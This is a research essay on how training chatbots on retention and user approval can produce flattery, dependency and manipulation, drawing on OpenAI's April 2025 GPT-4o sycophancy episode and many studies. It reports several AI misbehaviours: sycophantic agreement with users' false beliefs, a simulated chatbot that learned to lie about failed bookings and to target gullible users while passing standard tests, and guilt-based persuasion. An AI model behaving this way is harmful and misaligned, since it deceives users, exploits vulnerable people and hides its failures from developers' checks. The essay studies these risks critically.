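But three bits, the information in a choice among eight versions, are enough to pick a model that has already learned those phrases. If one of the eight is flattering and flattery brings people back, that version will do best in the test, and the company may release it to hundreds of millions of people. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, known inside OpenAI as HH, had done well in an A/B test.

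Small effects also add up over repeated rounds of selection. Suppose a company tests eight versions of a chatbot that vary in warmth, and warmth has a correlation of 0.3 with retention. The best of eight random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the version with the best retention raises warmth by about 0.3 × 1.42 = 0.43 standard deviations. If each new set of eight starts from the previous winner and varies as much as before, ten rounds will raise warmth by about 4.3 standard deviations. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants a warmer chatbot, and the ten choices convey at most 30 bits of information.

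Real progress would be slower. If random error in the test is as large as the true differences between versions, on average half of the winning version's lead is due to luck. The link between warmth and retention may also weaken or reverse as the chatbot becomes cloying.

However, engineers learn more from a test than which version won. Meta switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm partly because it raised breadth by 1.52%, and changed its guidelines for annotators after version 12. The three-bit limit applies only to the choice of a version, not to what staff learn from the detailed results and build into the next one.

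### Why developers count returning users

OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement company. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the decision was controversial. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, recalled colleagues asking why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

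OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". OpenAI reasoned that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that people ChatGPT helps will want to keep subscribing.

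There are good reasons to treat retention as a sign that a chatbot is useful. Returning takes effort, and rival chatbots are easy to reach. A person who acted on a bad answer may also discover the mistake before the next visit, so the decision to return can reflect results that weren't known when the person could have given a thumbs-up. Retention also covers everyone, including people who never rate a reply.

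OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. The wider range is better evidence of usefulness than the increased frequency, because people who depend on a chatbot for companionship have no obvious reason to start using it for unrelated tasks, such as help with spreadsheets. However, a habit of using the chatbot can also spread to new tasks.

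A monthly return rate is also a fairer measure of brief use than total time, because someone who uses the chatbot for five minutes counts as much as someone who uses it for five hours. But Amina still counts as a lost user. This is less of a problem for a general chatbot, which she may open again for chemistry, than for an app that teaches only algebra.

### When people return to something they enjoy less

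The objection is that people also return to things that do them no good. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it, and people with an addiction can keep wanting something even as they come to like it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for this pattern in a randomised trial with 2,028 British adults (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025).

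The team varied how relationship-seeking the model was by using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a trait. Relationship-seeking included simulating emotion, disclosing personal details and showing interest in the user. Each participant talked to one of five versions, ranging from very cold to very warm, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

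In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People who used the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger wish for AI companionship in the future. They did not find the chatbot more helpful, and a month of use made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health.

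Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their own answers changed. For 45%, liking and wanting rose together, as they should with a product that people enjoy. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the team describes as a sign of dependency forming. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. This rose to one more for every 11 when warm versions used for emotional topics were compared with cold versions used for politics.

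These numbers do not mean that 23% became addicted, because the trial measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended, and that sadness rose mainly in the final week, as they were about to lose access. The team also scheduled the sessions, so the trial shows a growing wish to return but can't show how often people would have returned on their own. Even so, it is strong evidence that people can want more of a chatbot without enjoying it more or benefiting from it. The moderately warm version produced the most attachment and the very warm one put people off, so developers who repeatedly selected for retention would probably end up with a pleasant, moderately warm chatbot.

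Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of people whose false beliefs had grown during long exchanges with chatbots. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Romance may have prolonged these chats, or people who were going to chat for longer anyway may have been more inclined to romance. A model like p(continue) doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it learns to give high scores to whatever tends to precede another message. A companion app's plea to stay, sent in reply to a farewell, could score well for the same reason.

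*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of companion chatbots over time. People who used them more at the start tended to use them more later, and heavier later use was associated with lower well-being. The indirect links between early use and later well-being, through later use, were tiny (−0.02 to −0.03), and there was no significant direct link. These results are consistent with heavier use doing a small amount of harm, but also with unhappy people staying with their companions longer.

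High retention can also come from a very attached minority. Fortune (2026) reported in February that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used the older GPT-4o every day. Some of them felt that newer models only claimed to love them, while GPT-4o made them feel loved. Their daily visits show how much they valued the chatbot, and some isolated people may well have been better off with it. But they count toward the return rate in the same way as the man who keeps reinstalling his companion, so the rate can't be used to tell who benefits.

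### The "Code Orange" memo

OpenAI had to weigh engagement against safety in the autumn of 2025. Its new default model, GPT-5, flattered users less and pushed back more against delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But many users found it colder. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025), by a journalist whose boyfriend works at Anthropic, reports that making ChatGPT less sycophantic reduced engagement.

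In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange". OpenAI ranks the urgency of improving its products as yellow, orange or red, according to Quartz. Turley told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the *Times*. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Sam Altman, the chief executive, moved to "code red", and Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI delayed its advertising plans to concentrate on ChatGPT. Palazzolo and Drew, in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate*, put the number of weekly users at 910 million soon after the end of the year, short of the billion OpenAI's leaders had hoped for.

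Factors other than safety also slowed OpenAI's growth. Users had expected a bigger improvement in GPT-5's abilities, and Google's Gemini grew from 450 million to 650 million monthly users between July and October. A company can also pursue a target for daily users without bringing back flattery. The speed and reliability improvements requested in the "code red" memo, for example, would benefit users as well. The target still creates a risk, because a team that needs another 5% by December has a reason to reject a version that is better for people but brings fewer of them back.

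OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports figures the company gave in October 2026, which show that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day and that fewer than 2% use ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. The low average is mildly reassuring about most teenagers but reveals little about the heaviest users, and 2% of a million teenagers is 20,000 people. Short use is also no more proof of benefit than long use, since a teenager can get a homework answer in two minutes and learn nothing.

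### Ratings given later

If immediate reactions are misleading, a company can ask people again once they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *RLHS* with a shopping assistant. The assistant could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. One customer needed an 8K television, and none of the three on offer was 8K.

The team trained one version of the assistant on ratings given right after the chat and another on ratings given after the customer had learned whether the purchase met the requirement. A language model played the customers and raters during training. The first version learned to mislead customers, for example by claiming that two of the televisions had 8K resolution, while the second told the truth.

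The team then tested both versions on 200 real people. It scored each outcome from −1 to 1: −1 if the person bought a product that failed the requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and 1 if they bought a suitable product at the lowest price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
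| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have chosen the misleading assistant. Delayed ratings suited this experiment unusually well, however, because the outcome was clear and participants learned it within minutes. People who ask whether to leave a job may wait years for an answer, and may never know how the other choice would have turned out. Liang and colleagues suggest having a model simulate the outcome, which takes few resources but depends on how accurate the model's predictions are.

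Kirk and colleagues' trial offers some supporting evidence from longer use. A company that asked users after one session how much they liked a warm chatbot would have measured a lead of 11 points, almost three times the lasting lead of 4. Asking later would have corrected that estimate, but the company would still have missed users' growing attachment unless it had asked about that too.

### Surveys and welfare measures

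Surveys can measure loneliness, mood, sleep and the wish to cut down, which chat logs don't record reliably. Kirk and colleagues used standard questionnaires before and after the month and could rule out all but very small effects of warmth on emotional health, with a margin of error of ±0.05 standard deviations.

Companies could add the same questionnaires to their A/B tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about 6,300 answers per group. Collecting that many is expensive for a university, but a company with hundreds of millions of chatbot users needs answers from only a tiny fraction of them. Getting answers from the right people is harder. The survey must include users who have left, or it will miss Amina's gratitude, and the results will mislead if one version makes unhappy users less likely to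 reply. For a tutoring chatbot, an exam that pupils take without it is a better measure than any survey.

Developers can also train a model directly on a measure of user welfare. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, argues that judging one reply at a time rewards agreement and reassurance even when a person needs to hear something uncomfortable. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes one alternative, a well-being chatbot whose reward combines several longer-term outcomes, including signs of progress like those in therapy, so that the model is not rewarded for retention alone. The team also set a rule to stop its A/B test if distress or complaints rose.

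The combined reward still depends on observed behaviour, so a chatbot could learn to produce signs of progress in users who have made none. According to the paper's ethics statement, a company that wanted only engagement could use the same method. The stopping rule is easier to adopt, because a company can keep its usual measures and refuse to release any version that makes people worse off. The company would need to set the limit before seeing the engagement figures, when nobody yet knows how much growth it would lose by following the rule.

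## Whether training on user approval produces flattery and manipulation

A company that rewards a chatbot for pleasing people may end up with one that flatters them. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Manipulation goes further and means steering what people believe or do by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. The argument that training on approval leads to flattery, and perhaps to manipulation, has four premises:

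1. A rating records whether the user approved of a reply, which is different from whether the reply was accurate or did the user any good.
2. Some users approve of agreement more than accuracy.
3. Training moves a model towards whatever its reward favours.
4. The developer's other rewards and tests don't fully offset this.

If all four are true, a model trained on approval will flatter people more than it otherwise would. Flattery may also have other causes.

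A woman who skipped her best friend's wedding after a quarrel over the price of a bridesmaid's dress might ask a chatbot whether she was right. An honest reply might say that missing the wedding probably hurt her friend and suggest calling her, while a flattering one might say that she set a healthy boundary and owes nobody an apology.

### Ratings of Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment: having false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't really one's own, or acting against one's values. A chat log seldom reveals a person's values, so the team mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a chat could have such an effect.

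The woman's chat could go wrong in all three ways. The chatbot might confirm her suspicion that her friend started the quarrel to get rid of her (reality distortion). She might ask it whether she is a good friend and accept its answer without thinking about it (value judgement distortion). Or she might have it write a message ending the friendship and send it unchanged (action distortion).

Claude Opus 4.5 rated each form as absent, mild, moderate or severe. It found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of chats, and severe potential for the other two forms was rarer. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such chats. The most common cause was the chatbot sycophantically agreeing with something the user already believed. It rarely made things up outright. About 8% of chats on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential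 for one or more of the forms, compared with fewer than 1% of chats on software development.

These rates are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a weak test on a four-level scale. A classifier that always output "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

The team then examined more than 500,000 chats that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Chats with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average chat. This was true of all three forms and consistent across subjects.

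The ratings also depended on whether users had noticed any harm. Chats in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief had an above-average share of thumbs-up too. The share was well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't their own. In those chats, users often expressed regret, for example by saying that a message Claude had drafted "wasn't me".

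This supports the premise that ratings record approval, but it also shows that approval gives some information about results. OpenAI similarly says that a thumbs-down in its own data usually means something went wrong. The argument still holds because it only requires that approval and accuracy differ in some chats.

The comparison can't show that users preferred a distorting reply to an honest one, because those who rated these chats never saw the alternative. People in distress may also give a patient listener high ratings regardless of what it tells them. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated chats over the year, but the team couldn't tell whether this came from a change in Claude, in its users, or in the mix of people who leave ratings.

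Sharma and colleagues also suggest that people may want to defer. Patients defer to doctors, and the team doesn't count deference as harmful in itself. If the woman hates writing difficult messages, her thumbs-up for a finished one may accurately reflect that she got what she wanted. Deference plausibly explains why users approve of ready-made messages and perhaps of moral verdicts. It explains approval of false beliefs less well, because someone who defers to an adviser normally wants the adviser to be right.

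The team also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models favoured disempowering replies, as users' ratings suggest users do. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited such replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. The reward model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, then picked the best answer from larger and larger sets. If it had favoured disempowering replies, their share among its picks would have risen as the sets grew, but the share hardly changed. The reward model therefore neither favoured disempowering replies nor selected against them. The model that labelled the replies sometimes gave near-identical ones different labels, so the test could have missed a small preference in either direction.

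### Experiments on flattering replies

Experiments can provide the comparison that ratings lack. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed the writer's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical chatbot over eight turns. The table shows the effect of the flattering version, in points on a seven-point scale.

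| | First experiment | Second experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Flattering replies made participants less willing to apologise, but also earned higher ratings. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one. Participants often called the flattering chatbot objective, fair or honest, and people who mistake flattery for impartial advice have no reason to rate it lower.

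Cheng and colleagues compared endorsing replies with disapproving ones and did not include a neutral reply. In the live chat, the two differed in rated quality by only about half a point, and more tactful criticism might have narrowed that gap. Participants only said how likely they were to come back, which may not match what they would actually do.

Some users dislike flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who stopped confiding in ChatGPT once they noticed it was flattering them, and now use it only for practical tasks. Many believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose to keep them engaged. But most of Cheng and colleagues' participants seem not to have noticed the flattery.

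A more serious objection is that users' preference for agreement may be weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three public datasets in which people chose between replies. A language model judged how strongly each reply validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved validation. The margin in the table is how often people chose the more validating reply minus how often they chose the less validating one.

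| Dataset | Who chose | Margin overall | Margin when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In all three datasets, the two replies were most often equally validating. When people preferred the more validating reply, the user's claim often deserved validation. These results are strong evidence against the idea that people generally want to be flattered.

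However, the premise has to hold for only some users and some questions, and in Chatbot Arena it does. Its users strongly preferred validation when someone was wrong about a moral or personal matter, as the woman who skipped the wedding may be. They were also judging answers to their own questions. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest why this might matter. People tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, and a person who asks a question shares any mistake in it, while a separate annotator often doesn't. If this explanation is right, thumbs-up data should be especially prone to flattery, because the person who asked the question also rates the answer. The three datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so the table is only suggestive.

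### How training amplifies a preference

Shapira and colleagues also worked out when training makes a model agree more with users' mistakes. Take all the replies a model might give to one mistaken user before reinforcement learning. Let p be the share that agree with the mistake, and let g be the average reward of the agreeing replies minus the average reward of the correcting ones. If training is gentle, then

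change in agreement ≈ p(1 − p) × g / β

where β is the size of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If 20% of replies agree at first, g is 0.1 and β is 0.5, agreement rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.032, or about 3 percentage points. If the reward favours corrections, g is negative and agreement falls. If only 1% of replies agree at first, the same reward adds just 0.2 points, so a model that is sure of its facts has little flattery to amplify. The formula fails under harder training, when a few flattering replies with very high scores can decide the result even if flattering replies score worse on average.

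Even the weak preference in Chatbot Arena could have a large effect when β is small. Excluding ties, its users chose the more validating reply about 59% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.36 between Bradley-Terry scores. If a reward model gave every validating reply that advantage and training fully maximized its objective, the odds of a validating reply would roughly double at a β of 0.5 and rise about 37-fold at a β of 0.1. A good reward model would do less damage, because it would learn that agreement earns approval mainly when the user is right.

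Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user hinted at a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. The team then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the argument requires, choosing from more answers led to more agreement on questions where the reward favoured agreement. On the rest, which were the majority, it led to more corrections.

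### Flattery before preference training

If approval caused most flattery, models should become much more sycophantic when developers train them on people's preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* on three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic replies just before and after preference training.

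| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a right answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Flattery in personal advice and similar chats | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The three models had already acquired most of their sycophancy from pretraining and from imitating example replies. Immediately after pretraining, all three agreed with users' opinions about 72% of the time, where 50% would have been neutral. The evidence on larger models is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an early finding of sycophancy in pretrained models did not replicate in OpenAI's models.

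Yang and colleagues' results are a good reason not to blame approval for most of the flattery in today's chatbots, but they are weaker evidence that training on approval is harmless. The team studied the standard preference stage of small open models, and a company that trains on thumbs-up ratings from a live product may get a stronger effect. Measurements inside the models also indicated that, in all three families, the preferred replies in the training data were more sycophantic than the rejected ones, although this often didn't change the models' behaviour.

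Approval may also have influenced the training indirectly. Many of the example replies were written by larger commercial models that had been through preference training, and a small model could learn flattery by imitating them. Yang and colleagues couldn't check this because the companies don't publish the details of their training.

### Simulated users and a vulnerable 2%

The most alarming evidence about training comes from an early simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a safety-tuned version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In each round, the chatbot held many short conversations, and training then made its best-rated behaviour more likely and its worst-rated behaviour less likely. The researchers tried this in four settings.

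| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool has failed | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a harmful first step, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | To leave out the risks |
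| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Before training, almost all of the chatbot's answers were acceptable, apart from some of its advice on harmful first steps. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The booking result is the easiest to imagine in an ordinary product, because even users who weren't gullible couldn't see that the tool had failed, so a false confirmation looked like good service to them.

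Few real people would reward a therapist for recommending drugs. In a second version of the therapy setting, the team therefore made most simulated users reward sound advice and only 2% reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. Background notes hinted that these 2% were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while advising everyone else properly. It could do the same when the notes instead contained a cue unrelated to gullibility.

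A small minority is enough because the chatbot can treat users differently. If the text of a chat shows what kind of user is present, the chatbot earns the most reward by giving that user what they approve of. Rewards for good advice from 98% of users therefore don't protect the other 2%. The chatbot also scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

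The team tried two main remedies, and both partly backfired. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even at as much as 75% of the data, these did little to reduce the harm in therapy chats. They did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on them. The second was to have another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about having made the booking and began casting doubt on the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. This was harder to detect than the lies.

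The study's users were simulated, and the researchers chose what these users would reward, so it shows what training does with such feedback but not how often real people give it. Williams and colleagues reply to this objection that collecting real ratings in such settings would be costly and perhaps unethical, and that the effect appears even if only a very small minority of users give such feedback. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which ordinary preference training taught models to persuade real people that wrong answers were right.

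Later evidence from live products supports only part of the finding. Meta's chatbot became more cheerful and said goodbye too often after training on heart reactions, and user ratings probably contributed to the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025. Neither Meta nor OpenAI reported testing whether its model treated vulnerable users differently. It is therefore reasonable to treat flattery as an observed result of training on approval, and targeted manipulation as a result seen in simulation that companies should check for.

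### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used other rewards and several rounds of tests before it released that update, so the episode shows how both can fail. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a fuller one based on interviews with employees.

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was building new versions of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards based on whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, follows the company's published rules for its models, and appeals to users. For this update, it added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data.

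The versions that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety went into an A/B test. A version called HH was the clear winner. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back the next day, according to four employees.

OpenAI also has staff try out each model by hand, which it calls a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, reported that HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, while three employees recalled that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI's release checks did not include a sycophancy test, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. HH had scored well and users liked it, so the company released it despite the team's concerns.

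The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a blunter diagnosis from inside the company, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

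The two replies to the woman who skipped the wedding can show how a change in weights has this effect. Suppose the honest reply scores 0.80 on the main reward and 0.40 on a prediction of user approval, while the flattering reply scores 0.70 and 0.75. If the main reward has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of w, the totals are

honest: 0.80 + 0.40w

flattering: 0.70 + 0.75w

The flattering reply scores higher when w, the weight on user approval, is above about 0.29, because its approval advantage of 0.35w then exceeds the honest reply's 0.10 lead on the main reward. At a weight of 0.2, the honest reply scores 0.88 and the flattering reply scores 0.85. At 0.4, the flattering reply scores 1.00 and the honest reply scores 0.96, even though the honest reply's lead on the main reward is unchanged.

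The example may also explain why each of OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial on its own. Suppose two teams each add a reward that tracks approval, both with a weight of 0.2. The honest reply still scores highest with either reward alone, but the two together have a weight of 0.4, which is enough for the flattering reply to score higher.

The update is not a clean test of training on ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Public complaints led to a correction within four days, so the checks arguably worked, but they corrected only the flattery that people noticed. The restored version, known as GG, was also flattering. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI restored it anyway because it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in science, mathematics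 and coding. A less flattering default, GPT-5, arrived only in August.

OpenAI promised to change how it approves releases. Problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, can now block a launch even when the A/B test results are good. The company added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

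### Other rewards that favour agreement

A second reward can offset the effect of training on user approval only if it doesn't favour flattery too. Developers increasingly have a language model grade replies against a rubric, a set of written criteria, and seemingly harmless criteria can reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric penalised replies that challenge the user's position, and the social harmony rubric rewarded replies that avoid correcting the user, even when the user has the facts wrong.

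The team trained a small Llama model on rubrics for 20 such values, and on opposite rubrics that discouraged each value. The models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The effect was consistent but small, and the team had picked these values because they seemed likely to produce it. Among values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

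Training for warmth appears to have a larger effect. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that it raised models' error rates by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by about 11 points when the user stated a belief. The extra 3.4 points measure sycophancy, since the only change was the user's stated belief. A company could therefore get more flattery by training its models to be friendly, even if it never trained them on thumbs-up ratings.

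### How current models score

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from the GPT-4o generation on forum posts by people whom others had judged to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. Across several kinds of personal questions, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did.

Newer models differ widely in how often they agree with users when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit such agreement and sent them to 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The lowest rate of inappropriate agreement was 0.18%, or about six replies, and the highest was 47.9%. Claude models were among those close to zero. A model graded the replies, and its grades matched those of human judges about 92% of the time.

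This range is the best evidence against the fourth premise. If some commercial models almost never agree inappropriately, developers can offset most of the pull towards flattery, at least in a test like this one. But each test chat was a single message, and the worst cases of chatbots validating users' delusions developed over dozens or hundreds of messages. A model that does well on this test may still start agreeing with false claims later in a long chat.

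The models were most sycophantic towards people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. On average, they agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from these users and 14% of messages from users who seemed open to disagreement. Models that had learned to avoid a thumbs-down would be expected to behave this way, but so would models that imitated ordinary human tact.

### Remedies with measured effects

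A developer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. In the simplest case, it equals the extra reward that agreement earned. In the wedding example with a weight of 0.4, a penalty of 0.04 would make the two replies' rewards equal. The team proved that this penalty changes the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible, but didn't train a model with it. An earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar penalty when choosing among several replies. Detecting agreement is the hard part, because a reply can support a false belief by leaving things out, and a chatbot trained against an imperfect detector may learn to mislead users this way.

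Yang and colleagues used steering vectors, like those in the trial of warm and cold chatbots, to reduce sycophancy in finished models. OLMo 3's average sycophancy score fell from 27 to 16 on a scale from 0 to 100, and its replies remained coherent. The other two models' scores fell by 5 to 6 points, which could be due to chance because the test had only 20 prompts.

Changing the rubric helped less. In the experiment with 20 values, rubrics that discouraged supportiveness and similar traits lowered inappropriate agreement by only about one point compared with a neutral rubric. Delayed ratings, as in the shopping experiment, did much more to keep a chatbot honest, but they work only when there is a clear outcome.

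Cheng and colleagues tried two simpler fixes, and neither worked. Making the chatbot sound more machine-like didn't make its flattery less convincing. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but the reply still changed their view of the dispute as much as when they thought a person had written it.

Developers can also limit the information they give the model about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before each message, much as a memory feature might. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the cause was the match between the profile and the user. The team suggests leaving such profiles out, or summarising them differently, when a task calls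 for correcting the user.

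## How knowledge of users can make a chatbot more persuasive

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that chatbots agree with a user more when given a short profile of that person. The same profile might also help a chatbot change the person's mind.

Persuasion is any attempt to influence what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons and lets the person weigh them. Personalisation means fitting a reply to what the chatbot knows or infers about the user, and a chatbot can personalise honest advice as easily as manipulation.

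A man tells a chatbot that his brother has died of bowel cancer at 51, and the chatbot's memory feature saves this. Six months later, he mentions that he keeps putting off a check-up. The chatbot reminds him that his brother died at 51, explains that bowel cancer in a brother raises his own risk, and suggests asking a doctor about early screening. This is personalised persuasion but not manipulation, because his brother's cancer is a medical reason for the check-up and he can verify that it raises his risk.

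If the chatbot wrote that his mother could not bear to bury another son, it would be using guilt to push him towards the same sensible appointment. Akbulut and colleagues call this process harm, meaning that manipulation undermines a person's ability to decide, even if the decision turns out well. Outcome harm is the damage done by the resulting belief or action.

Suppose a chatbot mentions the death of a user's brother to sell him life insurance. The death may be relevant, since a father without life insurance has good reason to think about what would happen to his children if he died. An honest chatbot would disclose who earns a commission and compare several policies. A chatbot that waited for the anniversary of the death, hid the commission and recommended an expensive policy would be exploiting his grief. One test is whether the pitch would still work if the man knew why the chatbot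 had mentioned his brother.

### What chat logs could contribute

Chat logs could supply facts about a person, such as a brother's death. They could also show which messages tend to change minds, whoever the user is, and when someone is receptive, perhaps late at night or just after bad news.

The memory feature would supply the facts, along with instructions on how to use them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes two sets of instructions. Under the first, the model should use judgement and leave out unrelated memories. The second makes personalisation the main goal and requires the model to always look for connections to the user's life. With the second set, the model could mention the man's dead brother when he asks a simple question about insurance prices, even if nobody at the company meant to exploit him. The notes could also include traits that the company has inferred and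 the man never stated.

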